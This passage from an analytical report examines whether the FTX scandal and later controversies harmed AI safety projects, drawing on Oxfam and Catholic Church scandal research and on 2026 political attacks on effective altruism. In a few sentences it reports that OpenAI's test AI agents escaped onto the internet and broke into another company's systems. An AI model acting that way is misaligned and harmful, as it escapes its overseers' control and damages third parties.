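Such a freeze can close an institute by itself. If a fifth of the staff leave each year and cannot be replaced, only about half remain after three years (0.8³ = 0.51), and they have little reason to plan long projects. GovAI, which began as the institute's AI governance group, had already left Oxford in 2021 to become independent.

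Someone whom reviewers had consulted about the institute's position at Oxford before the scandal gave a similar account, writing that its relationship with the faculty and the university was already "highly dysfunctional" by then. This person also wrote that Bostrom's troubles could hardly have won the institute allies. Former staff admitted in their retrospective that they had made "serious missteps" in communicating with other parts of the university because they had misjudged how people would receive their messages.

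Oxford said only that it regularly considers how best to organise its research, and that it had decided to close the institute after doing so. It might have said the same whether or not the email played a role, so the statement doesn't settle the question. The timing of Oxford's own inquiry is a little more informative. The university had cleared Bostrom by August 2023, some months before the faculty decided about the contracts, so if the email was the reason, the faculty acted on it even though he had been cleared.

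A forum commenter sympathetic to Oxford offered another explanation, that the institute had blurred the line between research and activism. The commenter thought a paper proposing a new national institute for biological security did not belong in a university. Someone else replied that social scientists make policy recommendations all the time, many of them far more controversial. The reply is persuasive about that one paper, but it doesn't settle whether philosophers in the faculty were uncomfortable with the institute's work more generally.

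The email may still have affected the last step, the closure in April 2024. Without it, the faculty might have lifted the freeze, or another department might have taken the institute in. Even then, the scandal would only have brought forward the closure of an institute that was already shrinking. If the institute would otherwise have closed a year later, the field lost one year of a small remaining team's work, some of which will have continued elsewhere. The loss of FTX money can have played little part, because the institute had been unable to raise funds since 2020 and could hardly have come to depend on a donor that opened in 2022.

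As with Manifund, any such loss would not be spillover, because Bostrom himself ran the institute.

### Distance without withdrawal

Some people and organisations have moved away from the EA name while doing the same work with the same partners. For an AI safety project, the label matters less than continued access to money, staff and rooms.

The contrast between words and behaviour is clearest at Anthropic. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who co-founded and run the company, have distanced themselves from EA, according to Transformer. Yet nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an EA conference in San Francisco early in 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Dario Amodei has also signed the Giving What We Can pledge.

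Anthropic may have distanced itself from EA because of FTX, but a company that sells to businesses and governments would have reason to avoid seeming to belong to any movement. Either way, a project that wanted to meet Anthropic's staff could still do so at an EA event. The recruiters' presence there was more useful to such a project than praise for EA from Anthropic's founders would have been.

Cari Tuna of Good Ventures told Forbes that she prefers to "emphasise the ideas over the label". Forbes India's *Change agents* places the remark beside the unwanted attention that Bankman-Fried brought to the movement, but the magazine made that connection, not Tuna. She and Dustin Moskovitz gave away more than $600 million in fiscal 2025 and were increasing their grants for safer AI. Her preference did not make her foundation leave AI safety, though it may affect how grantees describe themselves.

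The renaming of their grantmaker is weaker evidence still. When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it said the new name reflected its plan to work with more donors, with "co" standing for collaboration. FTX may have contributed indirectly, since Moskovitz had become preoccupied with the lack of other large donors after Bankman-Fried's money disappeared, but that would make the change a response to lost funds. The old name did not mention effective altruism, so changing it did not remove the term.

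Several other organisations also changed names that did not contain "effective altruism": SERI MATS became MATS, the research programme PIBBSS became Principles of Intelligence, and the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship became AIM. The Centre for Effective Altruism, EA Global, EA Funds and the EA Forum all kept their names. If shame about EA were the main reason for renaming, one would expect these four to have been the most likely to change.

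This comparison has three problems. An organisation that exists to promote effective altruism can't easily drop the words from its name, even if they become awkward. Founders who worried about the label may have left it out from the start, which a new AI safety group can do without announcing it. And the four renamed organisations are only those mentioned in accounts of the field, whereas a full count would also include small groups and those that have closed.

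It is hard to date the separation of university AI safety groups from EA groups. Students at Harvard and MIT were running separate AI safety groups by autumn 2022 and had begun recruiting before FTX failed, so separation had other attractions, such as reaching computer scientists with no interest in charity. When a campus starts an AI safety group after 2022 and its EA group shrinks, the scandal may have sped up a division already under way. This would count as harm to AI safety only if the two groups together attracted fewer future researchers than a single group would have.

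Organisations can also loosen their ties for administrative reasons. In 2023, EA Funds and Open Philanthropy set out to separate from each other. The chairs of two of the funds, including the Long-Term Future Fund, had joined Open Philanthropy's staff and planned to step down as chairs by October. Open Philanthropy planned to match other people's donations while the funds adjusted to losing its regular support. The overlapping jobs are enough to explain the separation, although on a timeline it looks like the largest donor pulling out within a year of FTX's collapse. A donor mainly concerned with protecting its name would have had little reason to pay for a gradual exit.

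### Refusals and new partners

A list of known withdrawals leaves out partners that declined when asked. Suppose a training programme asks 20 universities for rooms each year, and ten agree before a scandal but only six after it. The programme has lost four hosts, but the list records no cases because no university withdrew from an agreement. If the programme grows and asks 40 universities the next year, 12 may agree. It would then have more hosts than before the scandal, even though the share agreeing had fallen from 50 to 30 per cent. A record of requests would show this decline, but few projects keep one, and fewer would publish it.

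Universities and companies rarely have a reason to explain a refusal, and citing a shortage of space is easier than telling researchers that their donors are embarrassing. But CEA's own members expected it to comment on Manifund, and silence would have looked like approval. Public withdrawals will therefore come disproportionately from inside the movement, while outside institutions worried about their reputations are more likely not to reply.

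If Davis's description of an insular movement is accurate, it helps explain why so few partners announced withdrawals after FTX. A project whose funder, landlord and conference organiser are all part of EA has few outside partners to lose. Its partners within EA shared its association with Bankman-Fried, so dropping the project would not have improved their own reputations much. They had more to gain from dropping Manifund in 2026, when most of them had done nothing wrong.

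Lists of withdrawals also leave out how many partners a project had in total. Mox, for example, had 19 partner organisations in March 2026. If two had left by December and nobody had replaced them, Mox would have lost about a tenth of its partners. People would probably name those two on the forum without mentioning the 17 that stayed.

The evidence is better for partnerships that began after FTX collapsed. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, opened in May 2023 with eight people and $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Regrantors at Manifund added $335,000 that autumn. Apollo later tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release and grew to about 40 people. Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher who received $25,000 in July 2023, worked with Google DeepMind and now leads work on model transparency at the British government's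 AI Security Institute.

Manifund selected these cases as its best results, and some companies and officials may have refused other projects in the same months, so the cases are weak evidence of how often outside institutions accepted projects with EA money. But both recipients took money from EA-linked sources within a year of the bankruptcy, when the association was most embarrassing, and three leading AI companies and a government still chose to work with them.

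## What happened to other charities after scandals

Some much larger charities had scandals long enough ago for researchers to track their finances for years afterwards. Those cases give a rough idea of how much money a charity normally loses, how long the loss lasts and whether nearby charities that did nothing wrong also lose money.

*Spreading the News*, which used American charities' tax filings, found that donations fell after a charity reported theft or misuse of its assets, and fell further if the press covered it. The evidence is mixed on whether a charity can limit the damage by disclosing a scandal voluntarily. Studies of donation records had suggested that it can, but Willems and Faulk tested this in an experiment, in *Does voluntary disclosure matter when nonprofit organizations violate stakeholder trust?*, and found that disclosure did not help much. Donation records show what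 people did, but charities that disclose a scandal differ from the rest in other ways. Perhaps they are better run, and so better at keeping donors. Experiments avoid that problem, but they seldom follow people for long.

### Oxfam after Haiti

In February 2018 The Times reported that staff of Oxfam GB, one of Britain's largest aid charities, had paid for sex in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake and that the charity had covered it up. The table combines figures from two Civil Society articles, *Legacy boost sees Oxfam income increase despite ‘our most difficult year’* (2019) and *Oxfam sees income fall by £67m*, and from Oxfam itself.

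| Year to March | Total income | Legacies | Regular giving | Governments and institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | £427m | £18m | £52.2m | £209.3m |
| 2019 | £434m | £54.4m | £47m | £185.9m |
| 2020 | £367.4m | – | £44.3m | £168.5m |

Oxfam's total income rose in the first full year after the scandal because legacies tripled. The press reported that one businessman had left the charity £41 million. Excluding legacies, income fell by about 7 per cent that year, from £409 million to just under £380 million. It fell by another £30 million the year after, bringing the two-year drop to nearly 15 per cent.

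Although Oxfam is a household name, most of the income it lost had come from large funders. Income from governments and institutions dropped by £40.8 million in two years, and regular giving by £7.9 million. Civil Society's *Oxfam records £427m income despite fundraising slump after Haiti scandal* quotes the departing chief executive as saying that many institutional donors froze their funding in 2018, but most soon resumed it after their own audits. New commitments were affected more. Clarke's *The Credibility of International Non-Governmental Organizations (INGOs) and the Oxfam Scandal* reports that the multi-year contracts Oxfam agreed in 2018–19 were worth 30 per cent less than the previous year's. Some of the decline wasn't the funders' choice, since Oxfam had stopped applying for British government money, and Brexit later made it harder to bid for European money. Sight Magazine reported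 that Save the Children UK, which faced accusations about its own staff, also withdrew from state funding and expected to lose a sixth of its income.

Oxfam's small donors reacted to the Haiti scandal within days. Over one long weekend 1,270 people cancelled their direct debits, compared with about 600 in a normal month, according to UK Fundraising's *Direct debits cancelled as Oxfam Haiti scandal gathers pace* (2018). Within two weeks the number had reached 7,000, nearly as many as in a normal year. Bekkers (2018), in *What Oxfam cancellations tell us about donor motivation*, put the loss at 3.5 per cent of Oxfam's British income and noted that most donors kept giving.

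Oxfam's regular giving was down 10 per cent after one year and 15 per cent after two, so the first wave of cancellations was only part of the loss. Either more donors left later or Oxfam recruited fewer new ones. It was still trying to reverse the decline six years after the scandal, when it resumed spending on recruiting regular donors, according to UK Fundraising's *Oxfam looks to increase unrestricted income with more investment in legacies* (2024). It is unclear how much of the decline was due to the Haiti scandal. In its accounts, Oxfam attributes the decline to a sector-wide problem, that regular giving appeals less to younger people. It has also said it is impossible to tell how many supporters it lost in 2018–19 because of the criticism.

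The share of Britons who trusted charities fell from 60 to 54 per cent between autumn 2017 and February 2018, only returning it to about its level of the previous August. Trust in overseas aid charities fell from 40 to 36 per cent, while trust in most other kinds of charity held steady, according to UK Fundraising's *Public trust falls in overseas aid & development charities, nfpSynergy figures show*. With about 1,000 people in each poll, a four-point fall could just about be due to chance.

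People's reports of what they had already done were even further from their actual behaviour. Charity Times' *Over half of donors feel ‘negatively’ about the charity sector post-Oxfam scandal* reported a survey of over 1,000 people in which more than half said they would not give to Oxfam again and 5 per cent said they had already cancelled a direct debit to it. Five per cent of Britain's roughly 50 million adults is 2.5 million people, but Oxfam had counted only 7,000 cancellations. This gap is a reason to discount what EA's members told surveyors in the weeks after FTX about distancing themselves from the movement.

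### Charities that had done nothing wrong

Oxfam's sister organisations abroad are a fair test of spillover, because they shared its name but had not run its Haiti programme. Bekkers counted 1,700 cancellations in the Netherlands, or 0.5 per cent of Dutch donors, and 715 in Hong Kong. If a share of donors and a share of income are roughly comparable, the Dutch loss was about a seventh of the British one.

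Other aid charities seem to have lost even less, at least in Australia. Wood (2018), in the Devpolicy Blog post *Has the Haiti scandal caused a collapse in trust in Australian NGOs?*, describes a poll he commissioned a few months before the scandal. It asked over 1,000 Australians how much they trusted their country's aid charities, on a scale from 0 to 10. He put the same question to 500 more in March 2018, and the average was 0.2 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Another 500 people, chosen at random, saw a version that named Oxfam as an example, and their answers did not differ reliably from those of the other March group. However, if answers had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, a poll this size could not rule out a real fall of nearly half a point.

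Clarke suggests that the scandal and wider donor fatigue may together have cost British charities about £200 million, because total donations fell from £10.3 billion in one annual estimate to £10.1 billion in the next. This before-and-after comparison has no control group. The number of Britons who gave to charity had by then fallen for three years in a row, according to The Week's *Donations fall as scandal-hit charities lose public trust*, so the 2 per cent drop could have happened without the scandal.

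*Once bitten, twice shy* (Chou, Hsu and Myung, 2022) is the most direct test of how distrust spreads. It reports six studies, some using economic games and others using real donations. People who had recently seen one party betray another's trust were less willing to trust a newcomer, but only if the newcomer nominally belonged to the same group as the betrayer.

Donors' own accounts are harder to interpret. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donor Anger at Sexual Harassment Hurts Charities Even Where Abuse Didn’t Happen* describes a survey of more than 3,100 Americans and Canadians. Among those who had cut their giving to a charity over a harassment allegation, nearly 39 per cent said they had not given the money to a similar charity with a better reputation. The headline treats this as harm to the second charity, but that charity may only have missed out on new donations without losing any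 it already had. *Philanthropy scandals and regular donations* is better evidence of a real loss, since it followed regular donors from 2013 to 2020 and found that they gave less after bad publicity about charities. Emails from the charity reduced this effect.

### The Catholic abuse scandals

The best measurement of how scandals affect giving comes from a study of the Catholic Church in the United States. In *Losing my religion*, Bottan and Perez-Truglia (2015) located 3,024 abuse scandals between 1980 and 2010 by zip code and dated each one by its first news report. They compared changes in giving over the same years in places with and without a scandal. Because the scandals broke at different times in different places, the effect of a recession or a national news story could not easily be mistaken for theirs. They also found that giving had not begun to fall in the two years before each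 scandal.

Local taxpayers' reported donations hardly changed in the first three years after a scandal. From the fourth year on, they were about 1.3 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been, and they had not recovered after more than ten years. Catholics gave roughly 23 per cent of the money in these places, so if only they reacted, their giving fell by nearly 6 per cent (1.3 ÷ 0.23 = 5.7). Gifts to Catholic social-service charities fell by about 12.9 per cent, but this estimate is less certain. When the researchers also accounted for scandals in neighbouring areas, the estimated fall was 11.5 per cent and no longer statistically significant.

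The number of people working for religious organisations fell by 2.6 per cent in the zip code of the scandal, by 1.2 per cent in adjacent zip codes and not at all beyond them. Giving in the adjacent zip codes barely changed. Some of the decline in adjacent zip codes may not be spillover to uninvolved organisations, since some of the Catholics who stopped going to church had been crossing a zip code boundary to get there.

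Many of the accused priests had moved to another parish since the alleged abuse. Giving fell about as much around the parish where the priest was working when the news broke as around the one where the abuse had allegedly happened.

Other faiths gained at first from the Catholic Church's abuse scandal. Hungerman (2011), in *Substitution and Stigma*, compared American states with many and few accusations after the Boston Globe's reports of 2002. He estimated that the Church lost about 2 million members, or 3 per cent, and that other faiths received over $3 billion more in donations over the next five years. Baptist churches grew, but the Episcopal Church, which is much closer to Catholicism in structure and worship, did not. Bottan and Perez-Truglia found that the switching was temporary and that after about three years most of those who had left reported no religion. This is consistent with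 Hungerman's finding that the scandal led more people to report no religion over time. The estimated gains for non-Catholic charities were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Bottan and Perez-Truglia found no sign that the scandals had weakened people's belief in God or their trust in others. Their preferred explanation for the lower giving is that people who left their congregations were no longer around others who told them about good causes, asked them for money and noticed who gave.

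### How far the comparison holds

EA resembles a congregation in that many people hear about AI safety projects, and are asked to help, through its groups, conferences and forum. If the same mechanism applies, the damage would build up over several years as people drifted away, and an analysis from autumn 2023 would have missed most of it. CEA's programmes grew again in 2025, which counts against this, although newcomers may not have brought the same money or experience as the people who left.

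These percentages are a poor guide to what a scandal would do to a project that depends on one foundation. A project with a budget of $1 million might get $800,000 from a foundation and $200,000 from small donors. If the small donors cut their giving by 10 per cent, as Oxfam's did in the first year, the project would lose $20,000, or 2 per cent of its budget. If the foundation left, it would lose 80 per cent. If that happened to one such project in 20, the average loss from departing foundations would be 4 per cent, but 19 projects would have lost nothing from that source and the other would probably have closed.

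The reaction of Oxfam's institutional funders is therefore more relevant than that of its small donors. The institutional funders paused, made checks and mostly resumed their support, but committed less to new contracts. But they were judging Oxfam's own conduct, so a group that had only taken a grant from the FTX Future Fund would probably face a milder reaction, unless funders objected to the association itself.

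The findings about public trust hardly apply to EA, because so few people know what it is. Chou and colleagues' finding about labels probably does apply, at least among the researchers and officials who know the term. It implies that a group with "effective altruism" in its name or publicity would suffer more than one that only had the same donors. The number of monthly donors to EA Funds had fallen by about 20 per cent by September 2023. This fall is far larger than any these studies found for a bystander, and larger than the fall in Oxfam's regular giving over two years. Either donors saw EA Funds as part of the scandal rather than as a bystander, or much of the fall had other causes, such as the pause in fundraising campaigns.

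Recruitment is the biggest gap in this literature. A research note by ERNOP (2026), a European network of philanthropy researchers, summarises a study of how volunteers react to scandals. The moral intensity of a scandal affected their willingness to donate but had no significant effect on their volunteering. This is mildly encouraging for projects that need people more than small gifts, although a volunteer who already likes a charity differs from a machine-learning researcher who has several job offers and has yet to choose a field.

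### A study that would settle it

Harm to bystanders in these cases was mostly a few per cent or less. Bottan and Perez-Truglia could measure a change of 1.3 per cent because they had data on thousands of scandals and more than 25,000 zip codes. AI safety has had one very large scandal and a few small ones, and has perhaps a hundred organisations. If their incomes typically swing by 50 per cent from year to year, a comparison of 50 organisations exposed to a scandal with 50 unexposed ones could reliably detect only gaps of about 28 percentage points or more.

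A better study would count decisions instead of organisations. Projects would pool their records of every job offer, fellowship place and request to a university, speaker or referee from 2021 to 2025, with the date and the answer. Researchers would score how visibly each project had identified with EA before November 2022, using archived copies of its website, and note separately how much FTX money it had been counting on. They could then estimate:

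acceptance rate = project's usual rate + general rate that month + a × (EA label, after the collapse) + b × (FTX money, after the collapse)

Here *a* is the harm from association and *b* is the harm from lost funding. The monthly term removes the effect of ChatGPT if ChatGPT helped labelled and unlabelled projects equally. The researchers should also check, as Bottan and Perez-Truglia did, that the two kinds of project were not already following different trends before the collapse.

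If about 60 per cent of people normally accept, detecting a ten-point drop would take roughly 760 decisions in each of four groups (labelled and unlabelled projects, before and after the scandal), or about 3,000 in all. It would take more if people tend to give the same project similar answers. Finding enough of the earlier decisions would be the hardest part, because the field was small in 2021 and 2022.

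Even this would miss people who never applied, and it would not work for the largest donors because there are too few of them. To learn whether the FTX scandal deterred a foundation from giving, someone would have to read the foundation's internal grant assessments or ask the people who made the decision.

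## Claims by insiders and critics compared with the data

Some people who made such decisions, or watched others make them, have described them in public. Most did so for another purpose, such as asking for money, explaining a missed target or attacking an opponent. They also mean different things by "harm", such as an embarrassing name, a lost employee or donor, or an official who stopped listening.

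### Claims about the name

The best-known claim that the scandals did little harm is West's 2023 conclusion that sentiment towards EA had not changed very much overall. He was running CEA at the time, so he had an interest in reaching that conclusion. That interest matters less because he published his evidence and corrected it when readers found mistakes. The polls support his conclusion about average opinion, but they were too small to rule out a sharp fall among a minority.

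News reports usually say the opposite, that FTX's collapse damaged EA's reputation. An AFP report in Khaleej Times described the movement as "badly damaged" by the collapse. ABC Color, a newspaper in Paraguay, called it a hard blow to EA's image. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, wrote that Bankman-Fried's conviction had damaged the movement's reputation. All three statements are background in articles about something else, and none comes with a figure. Reporters often take such background from earlier coverage, so the agreement between the three adds little evidence. The claim fits EA's members better than the public. Many members had lost trust in the movement's leaders by December 2022, whereas few Americans knew enough about EA to connect it with FTX.

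Austin Chen of Manifund is a more convincing witness. In the announcement by Chen and Carol, he wrote that FTX's collapse had harmed its users, himself included, and "damaged the movement which I deeply care about". He was defending his decision to hire Caroline Ellison, so he had reason to play the damage down. However, he did not say what the damage was, and he was talking about the movement, not AI safety projects.

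The New Republic describes EA as "briefly fading into the background" after FTX and then returning to the news "in a big way" in September 2026. This fairly describes press coverage, but participation in most of CEA's programmes fell for two years and grew again in 2025, months before the Defense Department posted anything about EA. Renewed attention in 2026 therefore cannot have caused the recovery, and it may not have helped since.

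When Robinson told AFP that EA was "on an up", he pointed to attendance at the EA Global conference in New York in mid-October. CEA's figures for 2025 support him as far as its own programmes go. But a conference is a poor place to look for people who left. AFP interviewed a genetics researcher there, Nadav Brandes, who had found the movement's turn to AI "a little bit off-putting" until he decided he was wrong. Others who were put off and never changed their minds were not in New York to be interviewed. (His objection was to a cause, and would have existed without FTX.)

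### Claims about projects

Cate Hall made the clearest prediction of spillover, warning that Ellison's job would cause "collateral damage" to all sorts of EA organisations. She posted this within hours of the announcement, before there was any damage to report. The only withdrawal that became public was CEA's, and it was directed at Manifund itself. Hall may still be right, because other organisations would not necessarily know why a donor or candidate had lost interest.

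CEA's leaders have given a specific example of harder recruitment, the candidate who was reluctant to put EA on her CV. They gave it while explaining why they had missed a hiring target, so they had an incentive to blame reputational damage that others had caused. They also gave other reasons for missing the target, which makes their account easier to believe.

Application counts could not have revealed that candidate's doubts, whether or not she applied, and MATS applications could have risen even if many people shared them. Her remark shows that EA's name can put off a good candidate, but she was one person considering a job at the movement's central organisation. A research group without EA in its name may never have had this problem.

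The only evidence about whether the scandals affected meetings with officials is testimony, most of it second-hand. West had heard that people in policy were "spooked" by FTX. Nobody publishes a count of refused meetings, and an official who wants to avoid a group can say they are busy. West's remark is a reason to ask the staff of AI policy groups whether meetings became harder to get in early 2023 and, if so, for how long.

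Lightcone's account of its lost funding is better supported because Dustin Moskovitz responded to it. Habryka blamed Moskovitz's concern for his own reputation, but he did so in an appeal for donations, where admitting that a funder doubted the work would have hurt the appeal. Moskovitz had an interest in saying that he was merely short of time. Yet he conceded part of Habryka's account, and the points they agree on are probably true because their interests differed. None of this is visible in the field's funding totals.

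A speaker's account of the damage can depend more on why they are speaking than on which organisation they belong to. In 2026, CEA's leaders called EA's damaged reputation an obstacle when explaining slow hiring, but described the movement as on the rise when a reporter asked how it was doing. Both can be true, since a conference can grow while one team struggles to hire. Still, the field would look either badly hurt by scandal or recovered, depending on whether someone read only fundraising appeals or only press interviews.

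### What the Trump administration objected to

If AI safety had lost its influence in Washington because of FTX, we would expect its opponents there to mention the fraud. In 2026, those opponents explained at some length what they disliked about EA.

The campaign began before the Defense Department's post. In May 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, attacked a network of "AI doomers" on his podcast. He called them "committed leftists" who wanted to give the government as much power as possible, according to Mint's *The AI CEO fighting Trump over the future of technology*. *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026) describes the rest of Sacks's theory: companies such as Anthropic talk about danger because they expect the resulting rules to hurt their competitors, and the final aim is control of AI by global institutions. Sacks uses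 the term "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the EA-linked organisations that he believes are pushing for those rules.

In a dispute over contract terms early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, mocked "defective altruism". The company's statement, quoted in Flux's *The Hegsethian jihad against Anthropic*, ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth could have brought up FTX, because Bankman-Fried had been an early investor in Anthropic, as The Standard's *Effective Altruism* notes.

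The events that set off the autumn attacks also concerned AI. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped onto the internet and broken into another company's systems. On 9 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and public attention to the risk surged, according to *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Chip shares fell, and on 14 September Trump began to denounce what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centres. The Defense Department's line "Americanism, not effective altruism" followed within about a day. By 17 September, the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy, according to *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*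 (Gold, 2026).

A week later, a memo attacking EA as alarmist, globalist and cult-like circulated in the White House, according to ABC Color's summary of Axios's reporting. AFP quoted the memo's charge that the movement preferred "shrimp over families", a reference to some members' concern for farmed shrimp. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described an effort by Trump's allies to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism".

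| Date | Speaker | Position | Stated objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | David Sacks | Venture capitalist, then Trump's AI adviser | "Doomers" want more government power over AI |
| Early 2026 | Pete Hegseth | Defence secretary, in dispute with Anthropic | Anthropic's limits on military use |
| September 2026 | Donald Trump | President, committed to fast AI growth | AI risk is a hoax, and China gains from it |
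| September 2026 | Emil Michael | The Pentagon's chief technology officer | AI safety comes from a "pretty dystopian" ideology |
| September 2026 | Shyam Sankar | Chief technology officer of Palantir, a military software supplier | A small enlightened group wants to restrict everyone else |
| September 2026 | White House memo | Internal document | EA is alarmist, globalist and cult-like, and puts shrimp first |

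None of these objections mentions FTX. The memo may mention it elsewhere, since FTX's fraud is an obvious way to discredit the movement, but fraud was not the charge that people repeated. On 11 September, three days before Trump's first outburst that week, Manifund revealed that it had hired Ellison. This gave the attackers a new reason to bring up FTX, but the officials still talked about regulation and China.

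Peter Singer agreed, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, that the movement's work on AI risk was what had angered the administration. His interests are opposed to Sacks's, so their agreement about the cause is stronger evidence than either man's word alone.

FTX might have helped the attacks indirectly by making EA an easier target. The Economist, as reprinted by Hindustan Times, complained that opponents of AI "doomerism" find it easier to attack the people than the argument. A link to a notorious fraud makes those people easier still to attack. But Futrelle points out that most Americans have never heard of EA, and polls support this. Most people who saw the Defense Department's post did not associate EA with Bankman-Fried. The phrase "shrimp over families" exploits a reputation for strangeness that EA had before 2022. The quarrel with Anthropic and the fear of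 a slowdown in AI investment would have existed without the fraud, so the attacks very probably would have too.

Journalists often told readers about the connection anyway. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) describes a New York Post story that tied people calling for a slowdown to EA, then itself introduces Bankman-Fried as one of the movement's most visible supporters. Scribner did the same in an aside. Some people may therefore have learned about the fraud from coverage of a political attack unrelated to it, and a later poll could record the result as damage from FTX.

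### Critics who do use FTX

FTX matters more to commentators than to officials. Futrelle, writing from the left in The Nation, thinks EA's excesses are far worse than its fears about AI, and his article opens with a photograph of Bankman-Fried. The New Republic uses Bankman-Fried to argue that EA gives the very rich a moral excuse for seeking power. Both object to billionaires and are unlikely to welcome Sacks as an ally.

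On the right, The Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism—and Why Is It Awful?* relies most heavily on the scandal. It argues that effective altruists judge actions by their results and so will deceive people when enough is at stake, as Bankman-Fried did. Because many of them believe AI could kill everyone, the highest possible stake, The Dossier concludes that their warnings about AI can't be trusted. Such distrust is the most direct way the fraud could harm AI safety projects, since research groups and advisers have little to offer if nobody believes them.

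The argument has weak points. One of its examples of deceit is an AI campaigner who registered as a Republican to make his cause bipartisan, but he announced both the registration and the reason himself. Distrust of EA is also not a reason to dismiss the July incident, because OpenAI itself disclosed what its agents had done. The argument is stronger against forecasts of extinction, which most readers cannot check and must take partly on trust.

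The Dossier also contradicts the idea that the scandal crippled EA. It complains that people who had worked at FTX's foundation went on to do almost identical work elsewhere, and that the movement kept a "robust funding engine" in Coefficient Giving. The grant totals support the second complaint for AI safety as a whole, though Lightcone's finances show how badly a single project could do.

*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the conservative student newspaper The Stanford Review, is the clearest example of FTX being used against AI safety groups that had no part in the fraud. It lists the FTX Future Fund among the largest donors to Redwood Research, a safety research group, and adds that Redwood's founder once dated Ellison. It also criticises Guidelight AI Standards, which helped to organise an open letter for slower AI development, because one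 of its leaders had worked at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from the Future Fund. But by the Review's own dates, he worked at Longview from 2024 to 2025, at least a year after the Future Fund had ceased to exist.

This is an almost pure case of guilt by association. It shows that the association can still be used nearly four years later, but not that either group lost anything. About 1,300 employees of American AI companies had signed the letter in July, and in August Redwood and METR, an AI testing group, had published the first independent investigation of OpenAI's escaped agents. Redwood's old grant had evidently not kept it out of important work. The article came out after both events, so any effect it had would appear in what Redwood and Guidelight were able to do afterwards.

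Attacks on effective altruism vary in how much they depend on FTX. The Dossier uses FTX as its main evidence that effective altruists lie. The Stanford Review uses it as illustration, but its charge of a coordinated campaign rests mostly on Coefficient Giving, Jaan Tallinn's donations and old accounts on the EA Forum. DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* depends on FTX even less. It mainly objects that even a tiny chance of extinction can outweigh every other concern if one multiplies it by all the people who might ever live.

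The Stanford Review's method also suggests that dropping the EA label gives little protection from political critics. The experiments on betrayed trust found that suspicion follows a shared label, but the Stanford Review looked up donors, former employers and forum accounts from as early as 2014. A new name would not change that history, including who funded a project in 2022. Neither Guidelight nor Redwood has "effective altruism" in its name, and Trump's allies made Amodei the movement's public face even though he says he is not part of it.

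### Contracts, posts and partners

The largest contract at risk in these disputes was Anthropic's, worth $200 million. The Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control* blamed EA for the company's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms, and reported that Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic sells AI and does not depend on grants, so losing the entire contract would not be a loss to a funded safety project. Anthropic also set the limits itself, so the dispute resulted from its own policy rather than someone else's wrongdoing.

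In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run the federal centre that tests AI models. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities, and that an official would say only that it had decided to go in a different direction. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that Burns lasted four days and that the administration removed him over his ties to Anthropic. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*, citing The Washington Post, gives the same reason.

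Burns was removed within months of Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon and about five months before the "Americanism" post. The clash is enough to explain his removal, and none of the three accounts of it involves FTX. The case does show how quickly someone can lose a position because of a past employer, and an AI safety researcher considering government work would have noticed that risk.

The centre's later troubles are harder to connect with EA because Fall resigned after about three months. By November it had no permanent director, a $10 million annual budget and no new public research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Safety groups that wanted a federal partner for testing AI models therefore had a weaker one, regardless of what officials thought of the groups' donors.

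In September 2025 a former Defense Department official accused Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, of placing people with an "AI-doomerism worldview" in government, according to Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*. The article relied on a speech Matheny gave in 2017, five years before FTX collapsed, urging effective altruists to seek government jobs. RAND's spokesperson answered that Matheny valued a wide range of views and that existential threat was "not the lens" through which RAND approached AI. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* criticised his hiring of staff with ties to a nonprofit funded by an Anthropic investor.

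The best candidate for a partner lost to scandal is a conservative one. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traces Humans First, a campaign about the dangers of AI, to a project that the Center for AI Safety set up with early money from Open Philanthropy. Asked what had gone wrong, the conservative organiser Kremer said that the idea was great in theory but "just wasn't going to work", because left and right operate so differently. The newspaper reported that not everyone thought it was that simple. Money from the EA movement could have embarrassed a campaign aimed at Trump's supporters. If it did, the cause was probably EA's progressive reputation, a problem the centre would have had even without Bankman-Fried.

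None of these accounts names a grant-funded AI safety project that lost a contract, post or partner because of the September attacks. However, less than three months had passed by early December, and a contract that an agency decides not to renew may not run out until the following year. Later losses will also be hard to explain because the events came so close together. Coxon resigned on 9 September, Manifund announced Ellison's job on the 11th, and Amodei called for a slowdown on the 12th. A partner who stopped answering emails at the end of that month could have been reacting to the fraudster, to the politics or to a sudden surge in requests from other AI safety groups.

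### Who gets heard

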